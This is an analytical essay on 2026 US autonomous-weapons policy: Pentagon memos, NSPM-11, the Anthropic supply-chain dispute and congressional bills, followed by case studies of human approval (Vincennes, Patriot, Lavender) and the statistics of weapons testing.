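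This reply works less well for a careful commander whose radar-hunting munition has no radio link. The American proposal requires measures to cancel the attack only to the extent feasible. If lawyers judge feasibility at the moment of launch, engineers can remove the duty by leaving out the radio. If they judge it during design, the weapon's reviewers would have to ask whether it could have had a radio, given the effects of jamming, cost and weight.

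## The case for quicker approval and wider autonomy

The Pentagon's current leaders seem to worry more about weapons arriving too late than too early. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth told troops at Quantico, Virginia, on September 30, 2026. In the same speech, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would build and supply robotic weapons for the whole military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The war in Ukraine helps explain his case, since drones, many of them cheap, account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties.

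Supporters of quicker approval argue that reviews take time, troops can die while they wait for a weapon, and opponents won't hold back in the meantime. In its June memorandum ordering a new version of the directive, the White House blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents for slowing the adoption of AI, while competitors fielded autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, makes the point more mildly in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He expects any policy on this technology to be out of date within six months, and wants its writers to consider what adversaries are about to field.

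Whether a review is worth the delay depends on the weapon and where it will be used. If a new interceptor would prevent two deaths a month at a base under regular drone attack, a four-month review would lead to eight deaths. The review is worthwhile only if it saves more than eight lives on average, for example if there is a one-in-five chance that testers find and fix a fault that would otherwise kill more than 40 people. That is unlikely for an interceptor that fires over empty desert but plausible for one beside an airport. At a base that nobody is attacking, the delay would do almost no harm.

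The argument is therefore strongest for defensive weapons that troops need now. It is weaker for the radar-hunting munition, which could kill a busload of people on each launch, although a commander whose aircraft are being shot down would also have a good reason to hurry. The point about opponents is a reason to hurry only if the quickly approved weapon works, and an enemy's willingness to field unreliable weapons does not justify doing the same.

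The Pentagon could also shorten reviews by hiring more people to do them, but it seems to be doing the opposite. Its proposed budget would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. KJZZ reports that the office that helps teach staff the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February.

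### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth has gone furthest with weapons that stop drones. The memorandum he signed on September 28 asks for legal reviews within about ten days. As ExecutiveGov summarizes it, commanders should weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the weapon. Each approval step has an owner and a deadline. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's counter-drone work. If an office doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's front office.

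When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that troops can use a system while the paperwork continues. They must also reuse test results and clearances from other services and agencies. Under the memo, delivery counts as success only once operators have the training and permissions to use the system lawfully and safely.

In the corrected copy, dated November 5, Hegseth still presses officials to act quickly. They must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", and he promises that "self-imposed restrictions" will not hold up protection against drones. The changes Vincent describes concern which lawyers handle the legal reviews. Services now send completed reviews to the general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel named in the September version.

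It is sensible to count delay as a risk, because an official who blocks a useful weapon rarely gets blamed for the deaths it would have prevented. But the memo makes refusing a request so much work that the official may not think it worth the effort in a doubtful case. Interim approval is a better way to handle doubtful cases if it comes with tighter operating limits, such as permission to fire only over the base itself. Without such limits, it may just postpone the hard questions until after the weapon is in use.

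The memo also has less bearing on the directive than it seems to, because the directive already exempts many of these weapons from senior review and the Pentagon says the memo doesn't change the rules on operational use. The memo is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the Pentagon would approve a weapon that hunts for vehicles or people.

Hegseth's other plans could have wider effects. In October he told officials to look for regulations that slow the adoption of technology and that the department can change without Congress. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, he also wants about $50 billion to move from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. Senior officials review designs, not individual drones, so a larger number of drones won't overwhelm them by itself, but a large number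 of new designs and software versions might.

### What the AI memos and the targeting doctrine ask for

In a January memo, the Pentagon said it would become an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". That month Hegseth also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Arms Control Association thinks this order implies that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

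President Trump's memorandum of June 5, known as NSPM-11, is broader. It directs the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but does not identify them. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. The revised directive must be consistent with all of this and respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon must review it every year. Annual reviews would address Rounds's worry about outdated rules, but they would also give officials a regular chance to loosen the rules.

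Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. That fits the memorandum's tone, but its requirement that systems be controllable could prove quite strict. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. Read literally, this definition would exclude the radar-hunting munition, because nobody can correct it after launch. Under a looser reading, engineers could satisfy the definition by monitoring results and correcting the software between launches. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment," so the people revising the directive have little guidance on how much human judgment to keep.

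The military's new targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it, goes further in its predictions. According to a Bloomberg News story carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, but envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". These predictions appear in a chapter about the future and do not authorize any weapon.

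The doctrine is also more cautious than those phrases suggest. It warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

Its best argument for more AI is that software can compare data from several sources and catch mistakes. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck a girls' school that they had labeled as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg. Several targeting experts hope that automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps could flag such errors for human review. That is a strong reason to have AI check human decisions, but those checks don't require AI to initiate an attack.

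### "Always in the loop"

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That standard sounds much stricter than the other commitments.

| Source | What it pushes for | What it commits the Pentagon to on human involvement |
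|---|---|---|
| January AI orders | AI throughout the force, and supplier contracts that allow any lawful use | Staying within the law |
| April targeting doctrine | Preparing for AI that initiates actions | Responsible commanders, and caution about relying on AI without oversight |
| NSPM-11 | Removing barriers, and revising the directive | Systems that somebody can monitor and correct, and accountable commanders |
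| Counter-drone memo | Quick reviews and interim approvals | Existing rules on operational use |
| Statement to Bloomberg | – | A person in the loop for "critical operational decisions" |

Officials promise a person in the loop only in the press statement, which they can abandon more easily than a directive. The statement also doesn't define "critical operational decisions." If the critical decision is sending a munition to search an area, letting the munition choose what to hit wouldn't break the promise. The claim about target selection is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx gun in automatic mode, unless the Pentagon doesn't count the gun's software as AI.

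Another official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." This repeats the common mistake of thinking the directive requires a human in the loop, unless the official meant only that a person decides to launch the weapon.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses.

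Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, gives the dates. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump and Hegseth announced they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On March 3, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and the department's chief information officer soon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

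Amodei gave two reasons for the limit on weapons. He thought the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that humans should make the final decision to use force. More reliable models could eventually remove the first reason but not the second.

The Pentagon worried that a supplier could decide what the military's software would do. In NSPM-11, Trump made it general policy that no company may be able to block or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Horowitz and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, both say in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg,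 2026) that these provisions reflect the dispute.

The courts have split because the government used two laws. On August 27, a federal judge in California set aside a designation under one of them, finding that the law covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company's good-faith enforcement of its terms. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion under the other law. That law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product's design or operation, and the majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation.

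The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. It also found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might refuse work the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

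The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The company said afterward that it was considering all its options, including further review, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). There is at least one reported exception within the department. Freedberg wrote in June that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

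### Whether the directive is safeguard enough

The contract dispute was about whether Anthropic should trust the government's own limits, although the court cases were about supply-chain law. If a supplier accepts all lawful uses, only the law and the Pentagon's internal rules restrict how the Pentagon uses its product. For autonomous weapons, the main internal rule is the directive.

There is a reasonable case for trusting the approval process. If Claude is too unreliable to guide a weapon, testers should discover that and senior officials should refuse approval. Those officials answer to an elected president, whereas a company's executives have no comparable public mandate. If each supplier sets its own limits, a commander may also discover mid-operation that the software won't do what the plan assumed.

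But a supplier who shares Amodei's views has good reasons to want more. The directive allows the kind of weapon that Anthropic refused to support, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an emergency. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, as Trump ordered it to do about three months after Anthropic's refusal. Because the directive is an internal policy, a use that violates it could still be lawful, so a contract for "all lawful uses" would not by itself hold the Pentagon to the directive.

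Strict reviews under the directive could address Amodei's worry about reliability, but not his demand that a human make the final decision, which goes beyond what the directive requires. If the Pentagon's AI really doesn't select or strike targets on its own, Anthropic's limit on weapons would barely restrict the department today. The department's refusal makes more sense as a way to keep the option of letting AI do so later, which fits the new doctrine, and to oppose suppliers setting any terms at all.

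### The response in Congress

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth to question whether 90 days is long enough to study how changes in the rewrite might endanger American troops. He warned that weaker safeguards and shorter testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

Gallego also warns that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into attacking American troops or local civilians, hoping that the host country then closes its bases or airspace to US forces. By this reasoning, a determined opponent is instead a reason for more testing against interference. The risk seems real, but it varies by weapon. An enemy could do much less with a jammer that defends a remote outpost than with a munition that searches for targets near an ally's towns.

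He asked Hegseth to explain by June 26 how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had studied this kind of manipulation, and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory. He had not heard back when NOTUS spoke to him the following week, before the deadline.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense authorization bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the directive's review process. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the reviews just by revising the directive. The committee still favors autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

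As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft also sets out what the systems need to have:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to make it possible
- a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons, and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, which would extend the standard to planning software the directive doesn't cover.

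NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like. The phrase itself doesn't, but the features the bill requires would give it more content than it has now. Read literally, the draft would rule out the radar-hunting munition, which nobody can supervise in flight. The draft doesn't specify how much a supervisor must know or decide. It also relies on the testing office to check that weapons work against realistic enemies, which will be difficult if the office loses two-thirds of its budget.

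Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the coming revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thinks Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions about force. These views are consistent because a military can have stronger reasons to want weapons that work than to limit what it delegates to them.

The provisions may not become law. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a vote to begin debate on the Senate bill failed on July 14 and that the House passed its own version, 216 to 212, on July 22. After Thanksgiving, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a compromise, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again. Senator Jack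 Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, which took most of its language on autonomous weapons from a bill he co-wrote.

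## Does a person who approves each engagement exercise judgment?

Pentagon officials promise that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions, and the Senate's draft bill would require operators who can supervise and stop a weapon. Whether either measure ensures human judgment depends on what the operator does when a target appears on the screen.

The US position implies that approval alone will add little, because an operator who approves by reflex will pass on the machine's mistakes, and that better design, testing and training would do more to prevent them. The critics' position implies that someone who looks at the target and its surroundings shortly before a strike will catch mistakes that no designer could foresee. Both could be true, since Article 36 also wants the approver to be well informed. But when an approver fails, US officials would put more effort into the earlier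 decisions, while the critics would give the approver more time and better information.

Much of the evidence comes from three cases: an American cruiser in 1988, Patriot missile batteries in 2003, and Israeli targeting in Gaza. Each drew attention because something went wrong or seemed to, whereas a crew's decision not to fire on an airliner seldom leads to an official inquiry. The cases therefore show how approval can fail but not how often it does.

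### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars, computers and missiles that tracks many aircraft at once, but Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key himself.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. According to the tapes, the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military shares with civilian flights, and climbed steadily inside a commercial air corridor while transmitting a civilian code. The crew remembered an F-14 fighter descending toward them. Fogarty traced how they came to believe this:

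1. An operator picked up a momentary military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had aimed his identification equipment at the airliner as it left the runway and not moved it since, so it was still questioning the airfield. The code may well have come from a military plane on the ground.
2. The crew labeled the contact an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else challenged the label.
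3. The ship broadcast warnings on two distress frequencies and got no answer. The airline pilot, busy with the climb, probably wasn't listening.
4. When the plane was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was losing altitude. His own screen would have shown it climbing.
5. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him.

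Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. Once the petty officer was sure that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit that belief. The adviser testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything," explaining that he reacted to people he had worked with and trusted.

The Vincennes is a poor example of people deferring to a computer, because the computer's data was correct and the crew believed each other instead. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on that data.

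Rogers did exercise some judgment. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles and his adviser wanted him to, but he held off because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions he would expect from an attacker. He fired when the plane was about half as far away, after hearing that it was descending and speeding up. The large screen in front of him couldn't show altitude. When he fired, he had known about the plane for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds, and had spent most of that time on a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear.

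The commander of the US task force in the region also approved the shot by radio, on condition that the Vincennes crew warn the aircraft first. But he had no usable live data link, so he couldn't check what the crew told him. A second approval adds little if both approvers depend on the same mistaken report.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was probably not decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still coming straight at the captain from a military airfield and not answering. If the chairman was right, reading the screen correctly might not have saved the airliner, because the rules for dealing with unidentified aircraft, which other people had written earlier, would still have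 led the captain to fire.

That also makes it hard to argue that Aegis should have made the decision. The chairman pointed out that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. A program set to fire on any unidentified plane that ignored warnings and came within ten miles would also have destroyed Flight 655, even without any confusion about its altitude.

Another American ship, the USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracking the same plane. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. The account is unsigned, so it deserves some caution, though Fogarty confirms that data from the Sides showed a normal commercial flight. If the account is accurate, a crew that had much the same information but was not in a gun battle judged the plane correctly.

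### Patriot in 2003

Fifteen years later, a Patriot crew trusted its computer when the computer was wrong. Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew followed their rules of engagement and fired in self-defense, killing the pilot and navigator.

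The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had little information and about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had covered generic threats more than false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighboring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

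This was weak supervision, but the earlier decisions were weak too. The board lists eight contributing factors, and other people had settled most of them before the symbol appeared on the crew's screen. The programmed description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it drew on missiles from around the world, when the board thought it should have reflected what Iraq had. The planners of the Tornado's route home hadn't allowed for where the batteries were. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the cockpit instruments probably didn't reveal. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

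The Patriot batteries went to war with an identification problem that the Pentagon had reason to expect from earlier testing. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the main friend-or-foe system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Its members were "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. According to a July 2003 Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and tests in the region.

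The Patriot case therefore partly supports each side. It supports the US view that a person at the console can't make up for a badly prepared weapon, but it doesn't support the idea that judgment is safer with the officials who prepare the weapon. Those officials had more time and better evidence than the crew, and still left the fault in place.

The large number of friendly aircraft made the problem worse. In a month of fighting, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriots also fired on two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and an American plane that one battery took for a ballistic missile, and killed three aircrew in all. Friendly fire thus made up two of eleven engagements, or 18 percent, which matches the US Army Research Laboratory's figure. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties, about one in 20,000, would look like an excellent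 error rate in a test report. But because real missiles were so rare, nearly one firing in five was at a friendly aircraft, and a crew that had been told this might have waited a few more seconds.

The Defense Science Board described the operating procedure as largely automatic and thought this suited a heavy missile attack much better than the war in Iraq. It recommended "more operator involvement and control", with new software, displays and training to make that possible. The Army briefing was blunter and advised crews to run the system manually.

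Exercising judgment over each engagement is harder than it sounds. A psychologist who began working with the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s wrote for CNAS (2017) that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve. Unlike Patriot's automatic mode, its semi-automatic mode requires the crew to approve each engagement, but this doesn't help if the crew has learned to accept the system's recommendations.

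### Lavender

The Gaza case is disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible bombing targets. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) said it couldn't verify their claims.

The article, copied in the AI Incident Database, alleges that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. It did not require them to check why the system had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, mostly to make sure the target was male, despite knowing that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. In The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, an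 officer who handled dozens of targets a day describes having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

If that is accurate, an officer who approved 50 targets a day at 20 seconds each would spend less than 17 minutes a day doing so. About five of the 50 would be people whom even the army's own criteria didn't cover, and checking that each target was a man would catch almost none of those five.

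The Israeli military, the IDF, rejects much of this. In its statement to The Guardian, it said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

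The two accounts contradict each other about what the software does, but less about the approvals. The IDF statement describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. An army can require independent checks while its officers, under pressure to find targets, barely make them. The IDF statement also leaves out how long an examination takes and how often analysts reject a name. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the press account and the denial partly consistent.

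Later work hasn't settled the matter. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI nearly nine months into the war, argued that the evidence suggested the IDF had put speed ahead of accuracy, but that nobody could fully judge the claims unless the IDF opened up its systems. It doesn't seem to have done so since. The 10 percent error rate is also uncertain. A researcher quoted by Utrecht University says the military reportedly tested Lavender's accuracy only once, early in the campaign, and that outsiders can't verify the result.

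+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* points out that Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon, which makes the case awkward for the Pentagon's directive. If American forces worked the way the officers describe, a guided bomb dropped on an approved target would count as semi-autonomous and skip senior review. This would be true even if the operator spent only 20 seconds approving the target, because the directive doesn't specify how much thought has to go into selecting one.

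### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it or, like the Patriot crew, to do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students use a simple flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. They told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid might not be. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time. They had reliable information in front of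 them, as the crew of the Vincennes did, and often didn't use it.

Students in a simulator have little at stake, and an experienced officer might be more careful. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to a military one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), which reports two experiments with more than 500 participants. Each participant briefly saw aerial images with symbols marking the people in them as enemies or civilians. Participants then said from memory whether one of the images had been marked enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinion was random, but when it disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent before they heard the robot to about 50 percent afterward.

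The task was hard by design, and someone who isn't sure what they saw has a decent reason to listen to a second opinion, so this result need not mean that the participants were simply credulous. They knew that the robot could be wrong but not that it was guessing. The lesson is that an approver who has only a fleeting impression of a target will have trouble sticking to that impression when a machine contradicts it with apparent confidence. The participants were also civilians, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to a trained targeting cell.

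Experience with AI may help people judge its advice, but a little experience may make them trust it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. The study surveyed the general public, so it is only weak evidence about soldiers. But the directive depends heavily on training, and a short course that mostly teaches operators how good a system is could leave them worse at spotting its mistakes.

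None of this would have helped on the Vincennes. A crew that had learned to distrust computers would have been even more likely to believe the man shouting that the plane was diving. Approvers need a way to check a claim against an independent source, whether the claim comes from software or from a colleague.

### Who takes the blame

An approver who has little control over a system may still be useful to the people who built or bought it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such an operator to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

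Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. On the Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, then had to take over in a confusing situation. Designers, managers, software and crew had all shared control, but public attention focused on the pilots.

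The reaction to the Vincennes partly fits. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaks that blame had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis. But officially, the operators escaped most of the blame. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and recommended changes to the displays. According to the US Department of Defense, the secretary of defense had the one administrative censure withdrawn. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued that Iran bore the main responsibility, so an organization that wants to protect both its equipment and its people can apparently blame an outside party.

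Elish's argument fits the Patriot case better. The United States has told other governments that operator error is often to blame for such accidents. That explanation seems too narrow given the British list of eight factors, because even the crew's readiness to fire came from training that someone else had designed.

Operators can still be at fault. The adviser on the Vincennes had the correct altitude in front of him and didn't look. But the argument counts against one defense of nominal approval, that it at least keeps somebody accountable. Critics of autonomous weapons want a person who can fairly take responsibility for a strike, and someone with 20 seconds and no access to the evidence can hardly do that.

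Testers and senior officials may also accept more of a weapon's mistakes at the earlier stages if they believe that an operator will catch them. If the operator, in turn, believes that the testers have already removed the mistakes, nobody is really checking for them.

### What approval needs

The cases suggest that an approval reflects little judgment unless the approver has enough time, information that doesn't come from the system under review, few enough decisions to think about each one, and real freedom to refuse.

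| Condition | Vincennes | Patriot crew | Lavender, by the officers' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under four minutes, during a gun battle | About one minute | About 20 seconds |
| Independent information | On the consoles, but the adviser didn't look | Very little | Raw intelligence that officers didn't have to read |
| Number of cases | One aircraft, plus the boats | One contact | Dozens a day |
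| Freedom to refuse | Yes, and the captain held fire once | Yes, but training favored firing early | Unclear |

The captain and the Patriot crew had little time because they thought something was about to hit them. An officer deciding whether to bomb a suspect's home is rarely in that position, so the 20 seconds would reflect how many targets the army wanted and how many people it assigned to check them. The Guardian's headline put the number of targets at 37,000. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, or 26 days for 30 officers working eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes may well be too little for a decision to kill someone, but the calculation shows that the army could have given its officers more time.

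Information usually matters more than time. Another minute would have helped the Patriot crew because the Tornado's path was changing and the system would have detected the change. It would have been less help to the task force commander who approved the Vincennes's request, because he would have spent it listening to the same reports. An approver should be able to see something the system didn't use, such as a live picture of the target or a file compiled by a different team.

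The number of cases affects the reviewer's attention as well as the time available for each case. If a system is right nine times out of ten, a careful officer will find nothing wrong with most names, and after a few weeks the checking starts to feel pointless. A source called B. told +972, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that a person had to spend only a few seconds verifying a target, and that the checks had been more thorough at first.

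Whether approvers are free to refuse depends on what happens to those who do, not just on the written rules. A targeting cell that had to justify every refusal in writing, as Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum requires of officials who reject requests, would soon approve nearly everything. It also helps if the weapon fires only after the approver consents, so that no one is attacked while the approver is in doubt.

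An armed force can test whether its approvers meet these conditions by planting known false targets in exercises and counting how many they approve. Fogarty recommended something similar when he proposed that live missile exercises include drones flying like airliners near simulated enemies. If officers approve 95 of 100 false targets, their approval is a weak safeguard, however senior they are. The exercise has to match the real workload, because an officer who sees three cases in a morning and knows that one may be false will do much better than a tired officer on the fortieth case of the day.

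### Repair it or drop it

In all three cases, at least as the officers describe Lavender, the approvers lacked one or more of the conditions, so none of the cases tests what an approver with enough time and information can do. Supporters of the US position could therefore not rely on these cases to conclude that approving each engagement is mostly for show and that the effort belongs in design, testing and the commander's orders.

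The accident investigators mostly recommended fixes. After the Vincennes shootdown, they recommended showing altitude on the main display, making identification equipment follow the aircraft being identified, and training crews for crowded airspace. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control. Bad approvals usually have a fixable cause, so the first response should be to fix that cause.

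Sometimes a person cannot exercise judgment over each engagement, as when six missiles approach a ship at once. Requiring someone to press a button six times would only give others someone to blame. In that case, human judgment should be protected in the earlier decision to allow automatic fire, and the same conditions apply to that decision. The officer who makes it needs to know what else is flying nearby and must be free to refuse.

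Anyone who wants to skip approval should have to justify it by saying which condition can't be met, for which weapon and in what setting. A shortage of staff shouldn't count as a reason. The Phalanx gun easily passes this test. Defenders of the radar-hunting munition would have to show that a radio link wouldn't survive enemy jamming. Bombing a house whose occupant will probably still be there in an hour clearly fails.

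## Can testing and senior review replace judgment in each engagement?

If nobody approves each engagement, someone has to catch the weapon's mistakes beforehand. The US holds that testers, lawyers and senior officials can do this well enough for some weapons. Whether they can depends on how much testing can prove, and on whether the officials review the weapons that most need it.

### What a clean test record shows

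If a weapon attacks the wrong thing in a fraction *p* of its engagements, the chance that it makes no such error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When testers see no errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

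| Trials without a failure | The error rate could still be as high as | Wrong engagements in 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower, but testers can't establish that from a clean record alone. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6 percent, and testers would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 percent.

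Whether a 1 percent error rate is good enough depends partly on how often the military uses the weapon. A force that launches 20 radar-hunting munitions a year would hit a wrong vehicle about once every five years. A force that launches 100,000 would hit about 1,000 wrong vehicles a year. The Pentagon plans to field autonomous systems by the hundred thousand, so it needs much stronger evidence about each design, even if no single weapon becomes more dangerous.

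At ten test flights a day, 30,000 flights would take more than eight years. Testers can save time by flying the munition's sensor and software on an aircraft past thousands of vehicles without attacking any, but this tests only recognition, not the rest of the engagement. They can also run simulations, perhaps 30,000 in one night. But if the programmers never thought of a truck under a wet tarpaulin, the simulations won't include one, and the weapon may not encounter one until a real launch.

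### Why the bound weakens in use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the weapon will meet the same mix of conditions in war as in the trials. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

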